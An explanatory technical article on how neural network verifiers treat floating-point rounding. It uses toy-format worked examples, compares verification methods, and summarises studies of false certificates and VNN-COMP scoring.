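# Modelling floating-point arithmetic in formal verification of neural networks

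## What does a neural network verifier prove, and about which arithmetic?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that also proves chips and conventional programs correct, and is meant for aircraft, cars, power systems and other machinery where a rare failure can have serious consequences. Research groups have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a public competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered the latest edition, which included 3,618 problems on networks with up to 138 million parameters.

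Most of the resulting proofs concern the textbook idealisation of a network as a function on the real numbers. A processor instead works with numbers of fixed length and rounds the result of nearly every operation. The errors are tiny and usually go unnoticed, but a proof has to cover every input in the set, including those where rounding could change the network's answer. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) recall in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that numerical errors in type conversion have destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight and crippled an air-defence missile, with loss of life.

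### Networks, properties and verdicts

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector z, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer therefore computes

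ReLU(Wz + b),

and the network f feeds the output of each layer to the next. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. One row of W, together with its bias, is a neuron. A neuron with a thousand inputs needs a thousand multiplications and a thousand additions, any of which may round. The ReLU itself never does, since it returns either its input or zero.

A safety property consists of two sets and the requirement that every input in one gives an output in the other:

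if x ∈ D_in, then f(x) ∈ D_out.

For a collision-avoidance network, D_in might contain all situations in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and D_out all outputs that encode a command to turn. For classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. A network is robust at an input c, such as a photograph, within a radius ε if every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε gets the same label as c. The label is the position of the largest output. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses ε = 1/255 for small colour photographs, so each colour value may change by at most one step on the 0–255 scale of a standard image file.

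Given a network and a property, a verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Safe" means it found a proof. "Unsafe" means it found a counterexample, an input in D_in whose output lies outside D_out. "Unknown" covers everything else, often a timeout. VNN-COMP calls these verdicts "holds", "violated" and "unknown", and awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. A solver's query describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means safe and "satisfiable" means unsafe.

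A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it proves every property that is true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these definitions. Either is easy to satisfy alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "safe" whenever it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples, but its "safe" verdicts are unreliable because the search can miss counterexamples to a false one. SobolBox, a 2026 competitor, is close to this second program. It estimates the range of the outputs from well-spread samples, and its developer calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound".

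Some teams use "complete" a little differently. In the previous year's report, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of PyRAT, a tool from the French institute CEA-List, call it complete for ReLU networks because it always returns true or false given enough time. For a sound tool the two senses mean much the same, because if it proves every true property, any property it fails to prove must be false.

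The meaning of both words depends on what the property is supposed to be true of. This can be the *real-number model*, which is the network computed with exact real arithmetic, or the *execution*, which is the network as it runs with a given number format, rounding rule, order of operations and hardware. A verifier can be sound for the real-number model and unsound for the execution. Szász and colleagues call soundness for the model theoretical and soundness for the execution practical. A *false certificate* is a "safe" verdict for an input region in which the execution violates the property.

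A property that is true of a function in real arithmetic can be false of the program that computes it, even for a single activation function. The real function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but its computed value can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give an example in which the computed value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

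### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. It has a sign, an exponent, and a *significand*, the string of leading digits. In base two the first digit of a nonzero number is always 1, so the format need not store it, and the remaining digits form the fraction field. A normal number has the value

± 1.fraction × 2^exponent.

The IEEE 754 standard of 1985, last revised in 2019, defines the common floating-point layouts. The table compares the two most familiar ones with a 6-bit toy format small enough to work by hand. Here p is the number of significant bits, including the one the format does not store.

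| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | p | Smallest positive number | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.0625 | 14 |
| float32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 24 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float64 | 1 | 11 | 52 | 53 | 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

The 6-bit toy format is closer to practice than it looks, since chip makers already support 8-bit floating point for neural networks. *Floating-point arithmetic*, a survey by Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), shows almost the same system, but with a largest exponent of 2 instead of 3. The exponent of a toy number is the value of its exponent field minus 3. The bits 0 011 01 therefore stand for +1.01 in binary times 2⁰, which is 1.25, and 0 001 10 stands for +1.1 in binary times 2⁻², which is 0.375.

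Floating-point numbers get sparser as they grow. The toy format has a number every 0.0625 between 0.25 and 0.5, every 0.125 between 0.5 and 1, and every 0.25 between 1 and 2. A sum or product usually falls in a gap. IEEE 754 requires *correct rounding*, which means the processor must return what it would get by computing the exact result and then rounding it. The default rule is round-to-nearest, and if the exact result is halfway between two neighbours, the one whose significand ends in 0 is chosen ("ties to even"). So 1.625, halfway between 1.5 (significand 1.10) and 1.75 (significand 1.11), becomes 1.5.

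Correct rounding keeps the error of each single operation in proportion to its result. If fl(a + b) denotes the rounded sum, then

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

and the same holds for subtraction, multiplication and division as long as the result is neither too large nor too small for the format. The constant u = 2⁻ᵖ is the *unit roundoff*. It is 1/8 in the toy format and about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32. Numerical analysts call this formula the standard model, and most error analysis rests on it.

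Floating-point arithmetic does not obey all the ordinary laws of algebra. In particular, addition is not associative, as Szász and colleagues illustrate with the expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Just above 2²⁴, float32 contains only every second integer, so 2²⁴ + 1 falls halfway between two float32 values and rounds to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0. Reordering the float32 computation as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1, as does evaluating the original expression in float64, which can represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly.

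The rules change at the edges of the range. The *subnormal* numbers, which are 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.1875 in the toy format, lie between zero and the smallest normal number, 0.25. They have no leading 1, which allows values to decrease to zero in even steps. A product in this range has an error of at most half a step, but that may be a large fraction of the product itself. A sum in this range is always exact. At the other end, a result can *overflow*. In the toy format, 14 + 1 = 15 rounds to infinity, a special value with its own bit pattern. Operations with no sensible answer, such as infinity minus infinity, return NaN, "not a number". A verifier must account for these cases because every ordinary comparison with NaN fails, so an output of NaN violates any property of the form "output at least 0.3".

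### A neuron with three terms

Suppose a neuron adds 1.25, x and −1.25, where x lies between 0.375 and 0.5. The property to verify is that the output is at least 0.3125. All outputs are positive, so a ReLU would not change them.

In real arithmetic the constants cancel, the output is x, and x is at least 0.375. The property holds with room to spare.

The toy format has only three inputs in that range: 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.5. Adding from left to right with x = 0.375, the processor computes 1.25 + 0.375 = 1.625, which rounds to 1.5. It then computes 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25. This output is below 0.3125, so the property fails, and a "safe" verdict based on the real-number model is a false certificate.

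The first step made a relative error of under 8 percent, well within the unit roundoff. The second step, the subtraction, was exact, but it removed most of the number and left the error, so the final output is a third too small. With the same weights and number format, the property would hold if the processor computed (1.25 − 1.25) + x instead, which returns x exactly. It would also hold if the processor broke ties away from zero, because 1.625 would then round to 1.75 and the output would be 0.5.

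A network can also be unsafe in real arithmetic but safe in floating-point arithmetic. If the range is narrowed to x between 0.4375 and 0.5 and the output must be at least 0.5, the real-number model is unsafe, since x = 0.4375 gives 0.4375. The left-to-right execution is safe, because 1.25 + 0.4375 = 1.6875 rounds up to 1.75 and both representable inputs give 0.5. A verdict of safe or unsafe for one model therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument.

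### Which arithmetic current tools assume

Researchers have known about the gap for some time. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) gave concrete evidence that two verifiers were unsound, but the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still found only a few papers that took floating point into account. Part of the problem was that VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, had no number types, so users could not specify which arithmetic they meant.

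That changed with the new version set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). Each query now declares a type for every input and output, such as float32 or *real*. By declaring *real*, the user explicitly permits the tool to treat the network as a real-valued function and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the execution. Roy and colleagues allowed this because they considered it undesirable to declare the many real-valued tools non-compliant. That seems sensible, but the meaning of a float32 query still depends on the meaning of the network file, which is normally in the exchange format ONNX, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Manino and colleagues add that these files omit implementation details that a proof about the execution needs, so the number type alone would not be enough to determine the verdict for the three-term neuron.

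VNN-COMP mixes the two arithmetics in its scoring. Many entrants reason about real numbers, but when a tool reports "violated", the organisers run its counterexample through ONNX Runtime, an ordinary floating-point implementation. In earlier years they accepted inputs that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result against a rival that reported "holds". Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and concede that borderline cases still depend on the numerical details of the run. The organisers also test every "violated" result in floating point, but a "holds" result only if another tool happens to find a counterexample.

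### Four ways to search for a proof

A *SAT solver* takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Modern solvers guess a value, follow its consequences and, when they reach a contradiction, add a constraint that rules out the combination of values that caused it. To apply a SAT solver to a network, one can introduce a variable for each ReLU, true when the ReLU passes its input through. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, call the full list of these values an activation pattern. Fixing the pattern turns each ReLU into either the identity or zero. In exact arithmetic, the whole network then becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. One can also introduce a variable for every bit of every number, which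 produces a different and far larger formula.

An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") also accepts formulas that contain arithmetic, such as "y ≥ 2x + 1 or z is false". A SAT-style search handles the logical structure and selects arithmetic statements, and a specialised procedure checks whether those statements can all be true at once. The theory determines what the symbols mean. Over the reals, 1.25 + x − 1.25 simplifies to x. Over floating-point numbers, or over bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits that the solver can treat as machine integers), the solver can make such a simplification only if it holds for the rounded operations.

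*Mixed-integer programming* looks for values that satisfy a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The layers are already linear, and one variable q that is either 0 or 1 captures each ReLU. If its input a lies between known bounds l < 0 and h > 0, then y = ReLU(a) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ hq, y ≤ a − l(1 − q).

The inequalities force y = a when q = 1 and y = 0 when q = 0. The solver searches for the minimum safety margin over all inputs. If that minimum is positive, the real-number model is safe. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, uses this method for smaller networks.

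*Bound propagation* passes a set of inputs through the network and computes an *enclosure* for each quantity, a set guaranteed to contain every value the quantity can take. In the simplest version, the sets are intervals. If x is in [0.375, 0.5], then 1.25 + x is in [1.625, 1.75] and the neuron's output is in [0.375, 0.5], which proves the property for the real-number model. Interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on one another, so it bounds x − x by [−0.125, 0.125] even though x − x is always 0. Better tools bound quantities by linear functions of the input. When these bounds are still too loose, the tools split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, which is called branch and bound. Most current competition tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound, and many of them run on graphics processors.

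### Atomic or bit-level; exact, bounded or absent

Verifiers differ in two ways that the common labels "real-valued" and "bit-precise" do not separate. The first is whthe formula keeps each addition whole, as an *atomic operation*, or replaces it with a Boolean circuit over the bits of its operands, which is called *bit-blasting*. The second is whether the formula describes rounding exactly, bounds its size, or leaves it out. The three-term neuron, summed from left to right, shows the effects of combining these choices.

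| Rounding | Operations | What the formula states about s, the sum of 1.25 and x | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Atomic | s = 1.25 + x | Safe, a false certificate |
| Bounded | Atomic | s = (1.25 + x)(1 + δ), with δ between −1/8 and 1/8 | Unknown |
| Exact | Atomic | s = k/4, where k is the integer that brings s nearest to 1.25 + x, the even one in a tie | Unsafe at x = 0.375 |
| Exact | Bit-blasted | Each of the six bits of s is a Boolean function of the bits of x | Unsafe at x = 0.375 |

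The bounded formula allows s to fall to about 1.42 and, after a second rounding, the output to fall to about 0.15. The verifier therefore cannot prove the property, but it has no genuine counterexample either, because no run of the neuron produces that output. A bounded model can support a sound "safe" verdict about the execution, but it fails to prove some true properties.

The usual labels obscure the third row, where an integer variable can represent rounding exactly without encoding individual bits. The same method suits networks in fixed-point arithmetic, where integers stand for multiples of a fixed fraction. A verifier can also use a SAT-style search without modelling rounding exactly. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in 2026, borrows its search from SAT and SMT solvers but checks each case with enclosures and linear programming, and its formulas contain no bits of the weights.

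A claim of exactness also needs to specify the arithmetic it applies to. Alsmann and colleagues define finite-precision arithmetic by taking the exact rational result of each operation and then applying a rounding function. Their floating-point numbers are all normal, with no subnormals, infinities or NaN, so a proof can be exact for this format and still not cover an overflow on a chip.

The verifier's own calculations may round, just as the network's do. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, stresses that a sound method must account for both. In the earlier example, x lies between 0.4375 and 0.5 and the neuron's output must be at least 0.5. A verifier meant to bound the real-number model, but which computes its lower bound in the toy format without accounting for rounding, gets 1.6875, rounds it to 1.75, and arrives at 0.5. It therefore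 reports "safe", which is false for the real-number model, although it happens to be true for the left-to-right execution.

A verifier that calculates in exact fractions makes no rounding errors of its own, but Szász and colleagues point out that it still proves facts only about the real-number model, unless the deployed network also runs in exact arithmetic. The phrase "floating-point sound" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean either that the verifier's bounds remain valid despite its own rounding, or that they also cover the network's rounding. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness when their tool runs on a CPU, but the phrase alone doesn't establish which meaning they intend.

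## What goes wrong when a network is verified as if it computed with real numbers?

Most verifiers ignore the network's rounding for practical reasons. Over the real numbers, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and solvers for linear problems are fast and mature. These verifiers can handle far larger networks than bit-level tools can, and their proofs do not depend on a particular machine. However, a property proved this way can fail when the network is actually run. So far, researchers have found such cases mainly by deliberately searching for them, but the same experiments indicate when the problem matters in practice.

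### From a ReLU network to linear problems

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 2, two hidden neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x).

Suppose the property is y ≥ 1. Each ReLU either passes its input through (active) or returns zero (inactive), which gives four cases.

| Active neurons | Inputs | Output | Smallest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + (1 − x) = 1 | 1 |
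| ReLU(x) only | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x | 1 |
| ReLU(1 − x) only | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 1 − x | 1 |
| Neither | None, since x would have to be both ≤ 0 and ≥ 1 | – | – |

Each case has linear constraints on the input and a linear formula for the output, so it is a linear program. A linear function on such a region takes its smallest value at a corner, so the solver does not have to check the infinitely many points inside. Together the four cases prove the property.

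Deeper networks work the same way. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the solver can drop the inactive neurons and merge two layers into one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

This identity does not hold for a processor's arithmetic, because the processor rounds after each multiplication and addition. To compute x + (1 − x), it rounds 1 − x and then adds x, rather than cancelling x to get 1. In the toy format the result still rounds to 1 for every x between 0 and 1, so the property also holds for that execution, but the table above does not prove this.

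The main difficulty in verifying over the reals is the number of cases. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, consists of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Verifiers avoid most of these by computing bounds first. If a ReLU's input is positive throughout the region, that ReLU needs no case split. Early tools took seconds to days per problem and never finished some. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of just under two minutes per problem.

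The approach also extends to much larger networks. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems, within 100 seconds each, on two image classifiers with 17 and 19 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image). Manino and colleagues say the best real-valued tools can handle networks with over a million neurons. The largest network in their own benchmark for tools that analyse floating-point code has 170,000 parameters, and those tools struggle with much smaller ones.

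Another attraction of verifying the real-number function is that the proof is portable. The order of additions, the choice of convolution algorithm and the optimisations in a runtime library can all change a floating-point result, so a proof about one execution may no longer hold when the user updates a library or buys a new graphics card. A proof about the real-number function still holds, but only because it leaves out everything that differs between machines. Before relying on it for any particular machine, one has to show that the execution there stays close enough to the real-number function.

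*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) calls this missing step the implementation gap and observes that most publications on neural network verification implicitly assume that the guarantees carry over. The first version of VNN-LIB encouraged this assumption because it was a subset of a solver language for linear real arithmetic.

### How SoftSign decreases

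The computed SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), drops between x = 15 and x = 15.00000286, which are three float32 steps apart. This drop shows that a property can fail even when every operation is as accurate as the format allows.

At x = 15 the processor does no rounding, because 15 + 1 = 16 and 15/16 = 0.9375 are both exact in float32. At the larger input the exact sum is 16.00000286. Float32 values are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, and this sum lies halfway between two of them. The processor rounds it up to about 16.00000381, which makes the denominator slightly too large. The quotient should be 0.93750001, but it falls just under 0.9375 and rounds down to the next float32 value below 0.9375.

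The drop is only 6 × 10⁻⁸, which would rarely matter to a classifier, but it matters when the property concerns order. VNN-COMP includes such properties, for example for database networks that must give a larger output for a larger input. The problem is not limited to SoftSign. Manino and colleagues wrote 57 properties of ten common activation functions, such as monotonicity and symmetry, and found that 13 failed when checked by brute force in float32.

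### False certificates from a complete verifier

Such tiny errors do not necessarily overturn a verdict about a whole network. Users had occasionally seen verifiers give wrong answers on large benchmarks, but Jia and Rinard were the first to look for them systematically, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (posted in 2020, published in 2021).

They trained one network on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each network had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary layers of 100 and 10 neurons. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. It uses the commercial solver Gurobi to find the smallest *margin* in the region, where the margin is the original class's score minus the highest other score. Each pixel could change by up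 to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Rounding will not change a network's answer when the margin is large, so Jia and Rinard looked for images with a small margin. They took test images that MIPVerify had certified and darkened each one until it only just passed verification. They then found the input in the certified region where the margin was smallest and tried tiny random changes to it until the running network gave a different label or they reached the limit on attempts.

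Such changes can work because the rounding error varies irregularly from one input to the next. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the outputs fluctuated erratically even though no ReLU changed state. In real arithmetic, the outputs would have changed linearly with the pixel value.

They repeated the search for five implementations of convolution available through PyTorch, with 32 images from each collection. They found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases.

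| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch default, CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd algorithm, GPU | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it produced the most false certificates on both collections.

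The images came from the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, so the result does not imply that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and in 18 of those the label had already changed before the search began. The largest starting margin at which it succeeded was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the network's rounding, because Gurobi calculates in float64 and its own errors may have made some of these certificates false even for the real-number model.

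CROWN, a less precise verifier, did better on the same images. This incomplete bound-propagation method certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. Because its bounds are loose, it certifies an image only when there is spare margin, which can absorb some rounding. But this protection is accidental, and when Jia and Rinard could choose the network as well as the input, they obtained false certificates from CROWN under all five implementations. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports rounding-based counterexamples inside a radius that a conservative verifier had certified.

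Jia and Rinard warn that adding a safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 in order to claim 0.09999, guarantees nothing. For some networks, the claimed radius and the true one may differ by much more than the margin.

### A certifier that makes no rounding errors

Murray could separate the two sources of error by testing a certifier that calculates in exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues had built and formally verified it, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

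The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the real-arithmetic margin changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If m̂(x) is the margin the network computes at x, the certifier reports x as robust within radius ε when

m̂(x) > Lε

for every competing class. The check is conservative, because L has to hold across the whole input space and the margin usually changes more slowly around any given image. It was therefore reasonable to hope that the check would absorb rounding, as CROWN's loose bounds had.

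Whether it does can be worked out from the definitions. Let x′ be an input within ε of x, and let d be the amount by which the margin falls between them in real arithmetic. Let e and e′ be the rounding errors in the computed margins at x and x′. Then

m̂(x′) = (m̂(x) − Lε) + (Lε − d) + (e′ − e).

The input x passed the check by m̂(x) − Lε, and the check overestimated the fall by Lε − d. Neither amount can be negative for a certified input. The label can change only if e exceeds e′ by at least their sum.

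Murray first tested whether this ever happens, using three float32 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST. A search over all float32 inputs found counterexamples for each network. Murray stopped after 30 per network and confirmed every one in exact arithmetic. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Guarantees that small would not justify deploying a network, but the counterexamples show that a conservative check, carried out without any error, can still be unsound for the execution.

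Murray also tested whether false certificates occur for ordinary images at the radii that Tobler and colleagues had used (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). The test searched around every certified test image for another image within the radius that the network classified differently, allowing only the 256 brightness levels of a standard image file. It found none. The search was not exhaustive, so it does not prove that none exist, but the result is consistent with the formula, because the rounding errors of these networks are very small and most test images pass by a comfortable margin.

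Murray then supposed that an adversary controls the weights. The same search, run on altered versions of the three networks, refuted certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii.

| Altered network | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 of 9,549 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

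These counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss counterexamples. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, down from 98.40 percent, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points. The alteration increased the MNIST network's rounding errors about a millionfold but left its Lipschitz constants unchanged and its margins nearly unchanged. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish such a network from the original.

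A larger L would not solve the problem. Lε approaches zero as two inputs approach each other, but rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close they are. For example, as x goes from 0.375 to 0.4375, the computed output of the three-term neuron from the toy format jumps from 0.25 to 0.5, four times the change in real arithmetic. Murray's own certifier therefore keeps the real-number constant and adds a separate bound on the rounding error.

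### Competition counterexamples replayed in C

There is also evidence that the real-number model predicts the behaviour of running networks well. Manino and colleagues translated networks from two families of problems that first appeared in VNN-COMP 2022 into C with 32-bit arithmetic, then replayed the counterexamples that competition tools had found. One family contained controllers trained for tasks such as docking a spacecraft, and the other contained networks that estimate where a moving system is likely to be.

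Of the 208 benchmarks with an "unsafe" verdict, 206 still had at least one working counterexample. The other two, a ground robot and an oscillator, were both in the density-estimation family. None of the five counterexamples recorded for the robot worked, and neither did any of the six for the oscillator. That family had only 15 "unsafe" verdicts, so its failure rate was 13 percent, while all 193 "unsafe" benchmarks in the control family still had a working counterexample.

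This is reassuring for users who want to find faults in small float32 networks, though the networks had at most three hidden layers and Manino and colleagues tested only one C implementation. It is less informative about "safe" verdicts. One clear violation makes a network unsafe and usually survives a little rounding, whereas a "safe" verdict must hold after rounding at every input, including the one with the smallest margin. Manino and colleagues had no comparable way to check the 125 "safe" verdicts in the two families and wrote that they had no option but to trust them.

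### When the gap matters

A property proved over the reals also holds in floating-point execution whenever the proven margin exceeds the rounding error. Complete verifiers are the most vulnerable to rounding error, because they certify even properties whose margin is barely above zero.

The 2025 competition gives a rough idea of how common such narrow margins are. Kaulen and colleagues scored it twice, once accepting only exact counterexamples and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which they added because the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results from NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT rose from 7 to 58. The additional 51 are about 1.2 percent of the "holds" verdicts from these four tools in the regular track. These properties may well be true over the reals, but a change of 10⁻⁶ is enough to reverse the verdict,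 and float32 rounding in a deep network can easily be that large.

Lower precision increases the error. Murray repeated the search with the networks running in float64 and in float16, which has 11 significant bits. The radii at which counterexamples appeared closely followed the unit roundoff.

| Format | Unit roundoff | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
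| float32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

In float16, the largest of these radii exceeds 1/255 (about 0.004), the smallest change that a standard image file can record in one pixel. A gap that is invisible in float32 can therefore be as large as a recordable pixel change in float16.

Large intermediate values have a similar effect, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Adjacent float32 values are about 10⁻⁷ apart near 1 but almost 0.008 apart near 100,000. If a network adds and subtracts values of that size to produce a small output, their rounding errors remain in the output, as in the three-term neuron. Someone who knows only the final margins cannot tell whether this has happened.

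Ordinary training did not produce errors of this kind in the networks Murray tested, but a malicious developer could introduce them deliberately. Jia and Rinard describe a user who relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it does not account for numerical precision. The user of an untrusted network therefore needs a bound on the rounding error as well as good test accuracy and a certificate over the reals.

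## How can rounding be bounded while additions and multiplications stay whole?

A verifier that keeps each addition and multiplication whole can widen the operation's result by an allowance that covers any rounding the processor may do. The number of true properties it then fails to prove depends mostly on how fast these allowances grow from layer to layer.

### From one operation to a whole layer

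The formula fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ) needs a small correction for products and quotients in the subnormal range. For any of the four basic operations ∘, the full version is

fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ h,

where h is half the smallest positive number in the format. In float32, h is only about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. In the toy format it is 1/32, which is large enough to matter. The exact product 0.25 × 0.375 is 0.09375, which lies halfway between 0.0625 and 0.125 and rounds to 0.125. The error is a third of the product, whereas the relative term alone would allow only an eighth. For additions and subtractions η is zero, because sums in the subnormal range are exact. The formula does not cover overflow, which needs a separate check.

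Now add n numbers from left to right. The first two steps give

s₂ = (x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₂),

s₃ = (s₂ + x₃)(1 + δ₃) = (x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + x₃(1 + δ₃),

and so on. By the end, each term carries at most n − 1 factors of the form 1 + δ. Their product differs from 1 by at most (1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, and if (n − 1)u is below 1, that is no more than

g = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

The error of the whole sum is therefore at most

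g (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

No other order of addition gives a term more than n − 1 factors, so the bound holds for every order.

For a sum of 1,000 terms in float32, g is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the absolute values of the terms add up to 10, the error is at most 0.0006. That is negligible when the result is 5, but not when the terms cancel and leave 0.001.

The three-term neuron shows how pessimistic the bound can be. With u = 1/8 and n = 3, g is 1/3. At x = 0.375 the absolute values sum to 2.875, so the bound is about 0.96, but the actual error is 0.125. The bound allows for the worst rounding at both steps, although the second step was exact.

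A neuron also multiplies each input by a weight, so each term picks up one more factor. With γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, the computed dot product of weights w and inputs z is off by at most

γ (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|) + (1 + γ) n h.

Adding the bias rounds once more.

In later layers, the inputs already contain errors. If input j is off by at most eⱼ, the exact dot product of these inputs with the weights is off by at most the sum of |wⱼ|eⱼ, and the neuron's own rounding adds to this error. The ReLU cannot increase the error, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. A verifier can therefore compute an error bound for every neuron in one pass from input to output.

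These bounds are valid but can grow quickly. Suppose every neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and every input may be off by e. If all the errors push in the same direction, the neuron is off by 10e. If their signs are random, a typical error is about e. After six such layers, the worst-case bound has grown a millionfold, while the typical error has hardly changed. Much of the difference between the methods below comes from how they limit this growth.

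### Intervals that round outwards

Interval arithmetic needs no explicit formula for δ. Besides round-to-nearest, IEEE 754 provides modes that always round down or always round up. With these modes, a verifier can round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, which is called directed or outward rounding.

For the three-term neuron with x between 0.375 and 0.5, the exact range of 1.25 + x is [1.625, 1.75]. The toy format does not contain 1.625, so the verifier rounds it down and gets [1.5, 1.75]. Subtracting 1.25 gives [0.25, 0.5]. The lower bound is less than the required 0.3125, so the verifier returns "unknown".

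The verifier's format and rounding rule determine whether an interval contains the exact output, the computed output or both. The next table compares three choices for two input ranges.

| Verifier's arithmetic | Output for x in [0.375, 0.5] | Output for x in [0.4375, 0.5] | Guaranteed to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy format, rounded outwards | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.5] | Exact and computed outputs |
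| Toy format, rounded to nearest | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.5] | Computed outputs only |
| float64, rounded outwards | [0.375, 0.5] | [0.4375, 0.5] | Exact outputs only |

Intervals rounded outward in the network's own format contain both the exact value and the computed one, provided that the verifier performs the same operations in the same order. Rounding to nearest never gives a result below rounding down or above rounding up, so the computed value stays inside the interval at every step. Bounds rounded to nearest follow the execution more closely but can exclude the exact value, such as 0.4375 in the second range. Float64 intervals are too narrow to contain the much larger errors of the toy network. A verifier that uses more precision than the network is therefore more accurate about the real-number model but can be wrong about the execution.

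The second input range also shows why outward rounding is incomplete. The network returns 0.5 for every toy input in [0.4375, 0.5], so its execution satisfies the property "at least 0.3125", but the interval [0.25, 0.5] does not prove this because its lower bound is below 0.3125.

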